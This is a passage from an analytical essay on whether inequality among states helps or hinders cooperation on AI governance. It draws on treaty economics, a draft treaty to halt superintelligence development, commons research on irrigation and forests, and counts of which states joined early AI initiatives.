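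In this calculation, transfers first give each member what it would get by leaving, and the members then share whatever remains. If the total is too small to give every member that much, no transfer can keep the agreement together. The way members share the remainder affects how much each one gains but not whether the agreement is stable, so they could give poorer countries more of the remainder without driving anyone out.

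Other ways of dividing the gains can fail. In Colmer's example with five countries, this rule kept four of them in an agreement that achieved 76% of the possible gain. Two older bargaining formulas achieved 30% and 49%. The Shapley value, a formula that rewards members for what they add to the group, produced no stable agreement. Colmer had searched by computer for figures that would make the Shapley value fail, so the example doesn't show that it usually fails.

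Larger simulations also suggest that inequality can help when members compensate each other. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007) simulated 20 unequal countries that could trade pollution permits. In one case, stable agreements closed 47% of the gap between the emission cuts that countries would make separately and those they would make under full cooperation, compared with 5% for equal countries. For the same gap in the countries' gains, the figures were 72% and 9%. Unequal countries have more to gain from cooperating because they can cut emissions where it costs least.

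Finus and McGinty found that an agreement that includes everyone can be stable without transfers if the countries that gain most can also act most cheaply. But if those that gain most also face the highest costs, a stable agreement has at most three members. *A comment on ‘the anti-paradox of cooperation’* (Li, 2021) extends the result about this limit.

Inequality may have to be extreme to make transfers unnecessary. Under Finus and McGinty's formula, an agreement between one large country and three identical smaller ones can be stable without transfers only if the large country gains at least 12 times as much as each of the others. At exactly 12 times, its costs would have to be one ninety-sixth of theirs.

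For AI, this makes countries more likely to agree on testing than on limits to training, because training limits would require a country with leading developers to give up the most revenue and military advantage. Without transfers, the models would predict a small agreement on such limits or none.

These results come from calculations, not from observing governments. The models assume that countries know each other's costs and can rely on promised payments. They also assume that outsiders enjoy the benefits of an agreement without penalty, but powerful members may be able to put outsiders at a disadvantage. Emissions are also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Transfers could be money, as in the fund attached to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, or access to chips and AI models.

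### When staying out becomes worse

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the ability of some states to set up an arrangement that benefits them even if others stay out. Once they have done so, the others can no longer choose to keep things as they were. They may join because being left out is worse, even though they would have preferred no arrangement. One of Gruber's examples is Mexico, which joined the North American Free Trade Agreement after the United States and Canada had made their own free trade agreement.

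A transfer increases the net benefit of membership, B − C, while go-it-alone power reduces the outside option, W. A small state might have a payoff of 10 before a regime exists, 6 as a member, and 3 as an outsider once the regime is running. It joins because 6 is more than 3, but it is 4 worse off than before. Its decision to join shows only that membership was better than staying out once the regime existed. To find out whether the state gained, a researcher would have to compare membership with the situation before the regime.

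Power also affects the terms on which states join. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined international communications, including the allocation of radio frequencies. He argued that states may all want a common rule but disagree about which one, and that the more powerful states are likely to get the rule they prefer. They can influence who takes part in the negotiations and how the negotiations proceed, or use threats and promises to change what other states stand to gain. A weak state may still benefit from such a regime, but less than it would have under a different rule.

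Daniel Drezner makes a related argument about regulation in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He defines great powers by the size of their markets, because foreign companies that want to sell there have to follow local rules. Other countries have a strong reason to adopt a standard if the great powers agree on it, but rival standards can exist side by side if they don't. By this definition the European Union is a great power in AI regulation, although most frontier models come from elsewhere and a ranking based only on computing power would be different.

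Weak parties can be expected to free ride if Olson's argument holds, and to join if Gruber's does. Which argument applies depends largely on whether the regime produces a public good or a club good. If only members could buy advanced chips, for example, a country might join even if it disliked the regime.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal for AI that depends on dominant parties in this way. It sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to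 human survival.

The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Countries would have to move any group of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these would let developers do more with fewer calculations.

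Scher and colleagues treat this kind of restraint as something every country has to observe. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough estimates of how long others would take to reach the existing frontier, not of when anyone would build superintelligence.

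They therefore want the two leading powers to start a coalition and bring in the rest. They expect nearly all other states to join because of the two countries' political influence and lead in AI. Members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly economic sanctions. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

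The draft would reward joining and penalize staying out by allowing only members to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that can buy such chips today would lose that option by staying out, which closely resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power. Governments might therefore join because they fear superintelligence or because they need the chips.

The two leaders would also have most control over the terms. They would be the only initial members of the executive council, which could act only if both agreed. The council could admit more countries later. Each leader could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Training runs above the monitoring threshold, including those in other countries, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. In return, the council's members would pay the regular budget, much as Olson's dominant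 party pays for a good that others use.

A small state with no plans to train frontier models might accept such terms, but they would be harder to impose on other strong countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other states with large economies or armed forces would join only if membership suited their interests. Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its international status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound by the treaty's principles without becoming a party, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

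The main objection is that the plan assumes the consent of the two countries it relies on. Their power might bring in other states, but nobody has comparable power over them. Olson's argument does not explain why they would consent, because it applies to a party that gains enough to act alone, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would achieve only a short delay. Each country needs the other to stop, and each could gain an advantage by continuing in secret. The draft addresses secret work with inspections and intelligence gathering, but these help only once both countries have agreed to join.

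Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. In the numerical example, this would raise the largest party's estimate of its benefit from 150 to more than 200, so that it joins without a transfer. The outcome therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk. A leader who thinks the risk is small, or that domestic precautions can deal with it, may still see a halt as a bad deal.

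They also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments would give up less when they first joined, and each side could learn whether the other keeps its word. But joining the early stages would be weak evidence that a government would later agree to stop training larger models, which is a greater sacrifice.

Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which also gives a few powerful states a special position. That treaty has 191 parties, so an unequal treaty can attract almost every country. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence built by an outsider to that of a large-scale nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty could have just as many members and still fail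 because one country refused to join.

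## The view that rules and outside options matter more than inequality

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage forests, fisheries and irrigation systems together. She and her colleagues argued that the effect of inequality on cooperation depends on what each person stands to gain from the shared resource, what each could get elsewhere and which rules the group adopts.

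In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, Varughese and Ostrom (2001) studied 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much a group did together. Groups with greater differences in wealth did somewhat less together, but Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe the correlation as modest. In a sample of 18, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.47 (1 is a perfect correlation) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

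Many of the groups coped with their differences by creating several kinds of membership with different rights and duties, particularly where cooperation brought large benefits. But Varughese and Ostrom say this works only if the people who control rule-making themselves gain from putting time and effort into better rules. Power still matters in this account, because members who benefit from a bad rule may be able to keep it.

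### How a rule can change the effect of inequality

Suppose four farmers own 100 acres between them and want a canal that costs 80. The canal is worth 1 to each farmer for every acre they own. The table shows what the farmers gain or lose under two ways of sharing the cost.

| Acres owned | Each farmer pays 20 | Each farmer pays 0.8 per acre |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | Everyone gains 5 | Everyone gains 5 |
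| 55, 15, 15, 15 | Largest gains 35, others lose 5 each | Largest gains 11, others gain 3 each |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | Largest gains 65, others lose 15 each | Largest gains 17, others gain 1 each |

If everyone has to pay 20, the four equal farmers build the canal. In the middle row, the three small farmers refuse and the largest would lose 25 by paying the full 80 alone, so no one builds the canal. In the last row, the small farmers also refuse, but the largest can pay the full 80 and still gain 5. The relation between inequality and success is U-shaped, with failure at moderate inequality. If the farmers pay by the acre instead, all three groups build the canal.

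An outside option can undo this. Suppose the farmer with 55 acres has a well that would give him 15 after the cost of pumping. He would gain only 11 from the canal, so he stays out, and the others cannot afford it without him. They could win him back by cutting his payment from 44 to a little under 40 and making up the difference themselves. But the canal's total gain is only 20, so if his well were worth more than that, no way of sharing the cost would bring him in.

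### Forest councils and irrigation tanks in India

In South India, a "tank" is a small reservoir that farmers share. Easter and Palanisami (1986), in *Tank Irrigation in India and Thailand*, compared ten tanks in the state of Tamil Nadu, three of which had an active water users' organisation. They measured how much farm sizes varied around each tank using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

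| Tanks | Variation in farm size |
|---|---|
| Three with an active organisation | 24%, 31%, 33% |
| Two without one, with surplus water in most years | 51%, 66% |
| Five others without one | 72%, 86%, 91%, 91%, 104% |

The groups do not overlap. Easter and Palanisami's explanation is that farmers with similar holdings get similar benefits from the tank and have equal interest and influence in decisions about it.

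The two tanks with surplus water had little need of an organisation, so it is fairer to compare only the other eight. Among these, the three organised tanks were also the three with the most equal farm sizes. If organisation were unrelated to equality, this would happen only once in 56 times. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the villages may have differed in other ways that mattered more.

Organising seems to have been worth the money. At the three organised tanks, better management cost between 4.7 and 9.8 rupees per acre, and the extra irrigation brought gains of between 43 and 73 rupees per acre. When farmers broke the rules, the organisations fined them or cut off their water. Need also mattered, since farmers at the tanks with surplus water began taking turns to irrigate during the drought of 1983.

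Results from forests are more mixed. Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2002), in *Collective action for forest conservation*, studied village forest councils in the Indian Himalayas. They found some evidence that more equal land ownership helped villagers conserve pine forests, but none for broadleaved forests. This puzzled them because villagers have a greater interest in conserving broadleaved forests. Differences in caste had no visible effect.

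### What the large irrigation surveys found

A study of a few villages cannot separate the effects of inequality from those of other differences between the villages. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson therefore reviewed research on many irrigation systems at once, including surveys each had carried out.

| Place | What the research covered | What went with greater inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 127 irrigation systems and nearly 25 more | Worse water delivery and lower productivity, but no clear difference in physical condition |
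| South India | 48 village irrigation units | Worse canal maintenance, but no clear difference in rule-breaking |
| Central Mexico | 54 systems run by farmers | Worse maintenance once the choice of rules is taken into account |
| Northern Pakistan | 123 projects, including irrigation and roads | Worse maintenance at first, then better at high inequality |
| Philippines | 46 systems that the state had handed over to users | Worse performance where farmers upstream had much better access to water |
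| 15 countries | Published case studies of 47 systems | Less rule-following and worse maintenance |

The steepest decline appears in the case studies Tang compiled from 15 countries. Tang could classify family income inequality in 27 of the 47 systems. Farmers followed the rules and maintained the canals well in 89% of the systems with low inequality, 75% of those with moderate inequality and 17% of those with high inequality. Tang warned against inferring too much from this, because so many of the original studies lacked information on incomes.

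Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson conclude that differences among irrigators usually harm cooperation or have no visible effect. Economic inequality appears to cause some of this harm independently of differences in caste or village. They did not find that the benefit Olson's argument predicts from having one dominant member usually outweighed the harm. The surveys used different measures and controls, so their effect sizes are not comparable.

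These findings count against a strong version of Ostrom's view. If inequality had no typical effect, about as many surveys should have found it helpful as harmful. Nagendra (2011), in *Heterogeneity and Collective Action for Forest Management*, describes a similar gap in work on forests, where theory suggests that economic differences make collective action more likely but field research finds that they make it harder.

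The surveys also support part of her view, because some of the harm from inequality came through rules. In Mexico, unequal groups were more likely to distribute water in proportion to land instead of equally, and groups that did so maintained their canals less well. When Dayton-Johnson held the rule constant, inequality appeared to improve maintenance, but its overall effect was negative.

In South India, unequal villages were more likely to divide maintenance costs in proportion to land, and villages with that rule tended to cooperate better. Large landowners received more water under the Mexican rule but paid more under the Indian one, so inequality can lead groups to adopt rules with opposite effects.

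Who wrote the rules also mattered. Elites in the South Indian villages broke water rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, but farmers overall followed the rules best when they had made them jointly. A regime that a few leading states or developers design for themselves might therefore keep those few in but weaken everyone else's commitment.

### Whether cooperation is lowest at middling inequality

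The best evidence for the U-shape comes from Pakistan. Khwaja found that maintenance there was worst at moderate levels of inequality, both in land ownership and in what households gained from a project.

In Bardhan's South Indian survey, conflict over water within a village followed a similar curve and was rare where land was distributed either very equally or very unequally. But rare conflict does not always mean willing cooperation. Agarwal points out in *Gender Inequality, Cooperation and Environmental Sustainability* that people with social or economic power can impose what looks like cooperation on others. Where one landowner controls most of a village's land, conflict may be rare because the other villagers are afraid to complain.

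*Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, found that very high inequality can reduce cooperation. In the canal example, the curve rises again only because the largest farmer gains more than the whole canal costs. If he owned 75 acres instead of 85, he would lose 5 by paying alone, and extreme inequality would produce no canal either. The U-shape therefore depends on the cost of the shared good relative to the largest party's gain from it.

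### Private wells and other ways out

Farmers who own wells depend less on the shared tank. *Institutional Landscapes in Common Pool Resource Management*, a study of tanks in South India, reports that an increase in private wells strongly reduces collective efforts to manage the tanks.

Easter and Palanisami found that well owners were the most influential farmers around a tank. They could affect when the gates opened and closed and how much each farmer paid into common funds. Some gave away their share of tank water when it was scarce, but in several tanks well owners hindered tank management so that they could sell their groundwater at a high price for longer. A party with a good outside option may therefore stay in a regime and profit from its weakness.

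The failure of shared institutions can also lead people to seek outside options. Balasubramanian and Selvaraj, in *Poverty, Private Property and Common Pool Resource Management*, attribute much of the tanks' decline to the collapse of traditional irrigation institutions and describe private wells as one response. Wells then weaken cooperation further. If the same happened in AI, a state that lost confidence in a shared testing network might build its own institute and then have less reason to repair the network.

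The same tendency appears with other resources. In Mali and Mauritania, owners of large herds took much less interest than small herders in local arrangements to prevent overgrazing, and many of them did not live in the area. In western Rajasthan, large landowners lost interest in the remaining common pasture once they could grow fodder on their own land or buy it.

Poor people sometimes do the damage. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson also describe poor refugees in Senegal who cut down trees to make charcoal for the cities. But the refugees had few ties to their new home, so their poverty may not be the main reason.

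The irrigation surveys measured outside options more systematically. South Indian villages with better links to towns, for example by bus or telephone, maintained their canals less well, broke the rules more often and had more conflicts over water. In the Philippines, irrigation systems performed worse where a larger share of households did not farm. The first result shows that outside options in general make cooperation harder, but not how unequally villagers shared those options. The second is closer to a measure of inequality, because farming and non-farming households depend on water to different degrees.

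In theory, the effect of unequal wealth on conservation depends on how outside earnings rise with wealth. If a little wealth greatly improves earnings elsewhere but further wealth adds less and less, a farmer who becomes poorer loses the benefits of conservation faster than the benefits of the outside option. At some point conserving is no longer worthwhile, so a modest rise in inequality reduces conservation. If only the rich can borrow enough to take up good opportunities elsewhere, greater inequality may help or harm conservation.

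Better equipment can weaken mutual dependence too. In Nepal, Lam found that irrigation systems with modern headworks, the structures that divert water from a river, did worse on every measure of performance. Lam attributes this to the headworks strengthening the bargaining position of farmers near the source, perhaps because they no longer needed as much help with repairs from those downstream. In another Nepali system, the richer farmers were at the far end of the canal, so they did not have first access to the water. That system was better maintained than those with poorer farmers at the far end.

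### Why productive fishers oppose equal quotas

A rule can give the strongest party a reason to stay out of a regime even when that party has no attractive outside option. Johnson and Libecap studied shrimp fishers in South Texas, some of whom were much more productive than others. Individual quotas, or payments between fishers, were too hard to administer, which left the same quota for everyone. That would have restricted the most productive fishers most, so they had reason to oppose it.

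Suppose one fisher catches 120 tonnes a year and another catches 60. They need to reduce the total from 180 tonnes to 120. If they succeed, fish will be easier to catch and the profit on each tonne will rise from 1 to 1.6.

| | More productive fisher | Less productive fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a limit | 120 | 60 |
| Profit with a quota of 60 tonnes each | 96 | 96 |
| Profit with quotas of 80 and 40 tonnes | 128 | 64 |

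The equal quota raises total profit from 180 to 192, but the more productive fisher loses 24 and will refuse. Quotas proportional to earlier catches produce the same total and leave both better off, as long as somebody can check what each fisher lands.

A treaty that set the same limit on computing power for every AI developer would resemble the equal quota. A small developer that never reaches the limit would lose nothing, while the leader might have to abandon its next model. Limits in proportion to existing computing power would burden the leader less, but its rivals could object that such limits would preserve its lead.

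Distrust can also block an arrangement that might benefit everyone. Farmers on the lower tanks in one part of Tamil Nadu wanted a canal that would carry water from a large reservoir to every tank at once. Easter and Palanisami thought it was possible to take only surplus water from the upper tanks. But the farmers who used those tanks had no guarantee of enough water in a drought, and they organised against the plan.

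### Founding a regime and running one

Inequality may have one effect on whether a regime starts and another on how well it works afterwards. Ruttan (2008), in *Economic Heterogeneity and the Commons*, separates the problem of acting together from the problem of providing the shared good. For example, a rich farmer who builds a dam alone provides the good without any collective action. Ruttan tested predictions based on this distinction against case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems.

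*The Effect of Heterogeneity on Institutional Success and Conservation Outcomes*, a meta-analysis based on a database of about 150 case studies, makes a related criticism. Earlier researchers had defined success in different ways and mixed up several stages of collective action, which made it hard to draw firm conclusions about inequality.

Founding a regime requires agreement on who pays, who benefits and who decides. Unequal members are likely to disagree more about all three, and rich members may demand such a large share of the gains that poor members refuse to join. Once a regime exists, its members mainly have to follow its rules and keep contributing. A wealthy founder can get a regime started by paying the initial cost, but other members may still break the rules or stop contributing if they see the rules as unfair.

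Like studies of collaborative forums, studies of commons can miss groups that never formed. In a hypothetical set of 100 equal villages, 80 start irrigation groups, and 60 of those groups keep their canals in good repair. In a set of 100 unequal villages, 20 start groups, and 15 of those do the same. The equal villages have four times as many well-kept canals, but a researcher who visits only the existing groups will find that 75% do well in both sets and may conclude that inequality is harmless.

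Tang found that social and cultural divisions did not prevent good performance in community-run irrigation systems, but systems run by government agencies performed poorly wherever such divisions existed. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggest that badly divided communities may never have set up a system, or may have lost it before researchers could study it. An agency can keep a system going whether or not its users cooperate.

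Few of these studies examine why people decide to join. The nearest evidence comes from research on voluntary organisations. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that people in Paraguay and rural Tanzania were less likely to join these organisations where economic inequality was greater. Joining a local association is usually much less of a burden than accepting limits on one's livelihood, so inequality might have a different effect on more demanding regimes.

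Inequality may also help end a shared arrangement. Thapliyal, Mukherji and Malghan (2019), in *Economic inequality and loss of commons*, found that the state leased out more common land in more unequal Indian villages. Privatisation through the village's own government did not rise or fall steadily with inequality. An Ideas for India article on the same research notes that losing common land may itself make a village more unequal.

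### Why the choice of measure changes the result

Coleman and Andersson (2009) set out to explain why studies of inequality contradict each other. They analysed data from 1,311 households in 23 villages in four countries and found that the effect of inequality depended on which kind of inequality and which result of collective action they examined. They found no support for Olson's expectation that inequality helps people cooperate.

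A simple comparison shows how measures can disagree. Two villages each have five households and 100 acres.

| | Acres owned | Gini coefficient | Largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 60 |
| Village B | 40, 40, 20, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 40 |

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and rises as ownership becomes less equal. By this measure, village B is more unequal than village A. But village A has a dominant owner who might pay for a canal alone, while two households in village B own no land and may see no reason to help. A researcher interested in Olson's argument should look at the largest holding, and one who thinks very poor members drop out should count the households with little or no land.

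A ranking of states by AI computing power could hide the same problem. The largest state's share indicates whether it might pay for a shared good alone. The number of states without qualified evaluators is a better guide to how many would need help to take part.

### Whether anyone could show the view to be wrong

The view that rules matter more than inequality can become circular, because its supporters can credit good rules when an unequal group cooperates and blame bad rules when it fails. To test the view, researchers have to judge the rules separately from the results, preferably beforehand.

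Andersson and Agrawal (2006) attempted a statistical test with 319 observations of forest user groups in six countries. They found no systematic link between the users' social and economic characteristics and changes in the forest until they took account of whether local institutions existed and how well they worked. They concluded that institutions can reduce, increase or cancel the effect of inequality.

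Their later article, *Inequalities, institutions, and forest commons* (2011), used 228 cases from India, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda, Mexico and Bolivia and reached a less favourable conclusion about institutions. Inequality both within and between groups had consistently negative effects on forests. Effective local institutions reduced the harm from inequality between groups, but the article does not report this effect for inequality within groups. This suggests that good rules help but inequality still matters.

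Statistical controls cannot fully separate the effects of rules from the effects of inequality, because inequality influences which rules a group chooses. If rich members impose a bad rule, a researcher who holds the rule constant leaves part of the harm caused by inequality out of the estimate. Rules also affect inequality. In *Benefit Sharing Among Local Resource Users* (2015), Torpey-Saboe, Andersson and colleagues studied 350 forest user groups in 14 developing countries and concluded that secure rights to harvest forest products can help groups share the benefits more equally, especially where members belong to the same ethnic group.

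A stronger test would compare similar groups before and after an outside authority changed a rule for only some of them. The view would be in doubt if the change made no difference, or if unequal groups still did worse under the same rules and with similar outside options. A laboratory experiment could randomly assign unequal amounts of money and different rules. But such experiments usually measure how much people contribute after the experimenter has put them in a group, not whether they choose to join one.

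### What villagers have in common

Villagers who share a canal usually live close together, know each other's history and expect to meet again. A farmer who takes too much water may lose neighbours' help at harvest. These pressures weaken when an irrigation system covers several communities. In Mexico, maintenance was worse when irrigators came from more land reform communities, although a similar comparison in the Philippines found no effect.

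Villagers often have state support as well. In Kumaon, in the Indian Himalayas, villagers rejected the colonial government's claim to their forests and protested, often violently. A government committee heard more than 5,000 witnesses in 1921, and the government passed a law on village forest councils in 1931, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The councils that Somanathan and colleagues studied therefore relied on law as well as goodwill. Of the three water users' organisations that Easter and Palanisami studied, the only one with legal status also managed its tank best.

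At least within one country, a government can back a shared rule among AI developers in the same way, but nobody can do so for a rule among states. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson doubt that their results apply to international agreements, where a disproportionately powerful country might improve the prospects for cooperation. By contrast, *Inequality, Cooperation, and Environmental Sustainability* (2007) suggests that inequality may make cooperation harder for nations too.

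If Ostrom's view also applies to AI, two equally powerful parties should respond differently to the same regime when their outside options differ. A party's decision about joining should also change when the terms change, even if its power stays the same. If powerful parties stayed out regardless of the terms and their outside options, that would be evidence against her view.

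## Do poorer states stay out, and does help bring them in?

Most poorer states took no part in the early AI regimes. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found that 118 of the 193 UN member states were in none of seven prominent initiatives. Seven states were in all of them, and the other 68 were in some but not all.

### Counting the absent states

The seven initiatives were:

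- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention;
- a 2022 declaration by ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, which links governments and experts;
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

A state counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The advisory body left out two General Assembly resolutions and a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Almost every state supported these three texts.

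| UN regional group | States in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

These groups are regions, not income groups, and the Asian group includes rich Gulf states. The result also depends on which initiatives the advisory body chose. Only the seven G7 members were in every initiative, and no other country could have been, because one of the texts was a statement by G7 ministers.

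A second count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a group of Beijing institutes led by the researcher Yi Zeng. It covers 40 countries and five items: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 on military AI, and the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. Only the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have all five. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Zeng co-led, says these six signed all five, but the fifth item records attendance at a meeting.

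Fifteen of the 40 countries have none of the five, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. That number is probably too high. The index lists only eight of its countries as endorsing the 2024 military text, which about 60 states endorsed, so it seems to have missed some endorsements. Still, the Nordic countries show that wealth does not guarantee participation. Norway and Sweden did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, while Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did.

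Nobody appears to have repeated the UN count since 2024, and the result of a new one would depend even more on what it included. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and civil society. If a new count included the dialogue, no state would be listed as absent, even though attending doesn't commit a government to anything.

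### Why a state might be absent

A poorer state may be absent from a regime for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | What would point to it | What might bring the state in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invited it | It joins similar regimes that are open to it | An invitation |
| It cannot afford the staff or the work | It accepts invitations but misses meetings, or signs and then does not carry out | Money, training or equipment |
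| It is not interested | It stays away even when somebody else pays | A different agenda |
| It opposes the terms | It objects in public, votes against the text or asks for changes | Different terms |

The best-supported explanation for poorer states staying out is that they were not invited. The Bletchley Declaration was issued by the countries that attended the summit, so a state that Britain had not invited could not sign. Shortly afterwards, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, described work on AI governance as largely closed to everyone except Western democracies, their allies, big technology companies and a few well-known academics.

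Many states accepted China's invitation to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten of the first signatories were African and twelve Asian. Laos was among them, and Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later. None of these three had signed the Bletchley Declaration. However, a state might welcome an organisation that promises development aid but not want to sign a declaration on catastrophic risks.

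States invited to a summit may still have no say over the text it produces. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions, but the declarations were those of the G7 leaders.

Cost probably matters more when states carry out an agreement than when they sign it. Signing can be cheap because a country with an embassy in the host city doesn't need to send a delegation. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran and Sudan signed China's agreement through their ambassadors in Beijing and Vietnam through its chargé d'affaires, while Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

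Testing a model costs much more. The World Internet Conference report estimates that, relative to income per person, graphics processors and similar equipment often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* cites an index of responsible AI, covering about 135 countries, in which the Global North averages 55 and the Global South 27. The index rates domestic governance, so it is only an inference that a ministry that cannot regulate AI at home will probably struggle to send experts abroad. There is no known case of a government that wanted to join an AI regime but gave cost as its reason for staying out, which would be direct evidence.

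Poorer states also differ greatly. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) classify Pacific island states and Caribbean nations as a separate type. They argue that the concentration of infrastructure in a few places raises the threshold for building any AI capacity. Brazil or India could staff a national institute, but Tuvalu could hardly do so.

Many governments care about AI but have priorities other than safety. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. They do not separate rich governments from poor ones, so the result is only suggestive about poorer states. It fits the complaint in the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026)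 that the growing number of high-level AI events has marginalised many developing countries' priorities. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, so it represents one side of the debate.

The narrow agenda of the first summits may have put some states off. At Bletchley, governments talked mainly about attackers who use AI to build weapons and about systems that escape human control. Gruver-Barr and LaForge thought biased facial recognition, insecure work and a widening gap between rich and poor countries were more urgent, and a health minister in a country with no AI developer might reasonably agree.

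Poorer states show little sign of outright opposition. The World Internet Conference report argues that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence over decisions. That could be a reason to refuse, but an argument on their behalf is weaker evidence than an objection from one of their governments. Joining a rival body doesn't prove opposition either. Kazakhstan signed China's agreement and joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, within about a month.

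### The network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has members with small budgets and members with large ones, so it is one place to check whether those with little money contribute. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

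Having an AI safety institute was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists no Australian institute at the time, yet Australia attended the first meeting. China had set up a comparable network of its own institutions two months earlier but was not a member. Most founders had already signed a statement on AI safety science at the Seoul summit, which suggests diplomatic ties decided who belonged. But Kenya, the only African member, had not signed it.

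Britain's AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year. Late in 2025 Australia announced about A$30 million (roughly £15 million) to set up its own institute, less than a quarter of Britain's funding for one year. Canada's institute began with C$50 million over five years, which is about a twelfth of Britain's funding per year. Australia has a higher income per person than Britain, so its small budget reflects what the government chose to spend more than what it could afford.

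Members with less money take part in the work. In 2025 the network tested language models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and Kenya took part. A small institute with native speakers can find failures that a richer one would miss. However, a list of participants does not show how much each did. Most countries also lack the capacity for some tests. The World Internet Conference report notes that only a limited number are exploring joint tests for risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

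Kenya's membership suggests that a country with modest means can join a technical network if others want it there and the tasks suit it. One country is too few to show how often this would happen. Most poorer states have never been invited, so the network's membership doesn't show whether they would join.

### Which states ratify environmental treaties

Research on environmental treaties helps here because most global treaties are open to every state, so a lack of invitation usually can't explain why a state stays out. In *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004) examined whether 192 countries had ratified 22 major environmental agreements. They combined each country's ratifications into an index and looked for characteristics that predicted a high score.

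Countries with credible institutions, meaning governments willing and able to keep their promises, ratified more treaties. The best predictor of ratification was how many kinds of goods a country exported. Countries that depend on a few products, often former colonies that sell raw materials, ratified fewer. Export range accounted for nearly 60% of the differences in ratification between countries, partly because countries with a narrow range tended to have weaker institutions and civil society. A country's vulnerability to environmental damage did not help explain how many treaties it ratified.

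The study by Roberts and colleagues is the closest thing to a statistical test of whether weak states stay out of global regimes, and it suggests that they do. It also suggests that need alone does not make a state join, since vulnerable countries ratified no more than others. But the researchers compared countries at one point in time, and dependence on a few exports may accompany other disadvantages that matter more.

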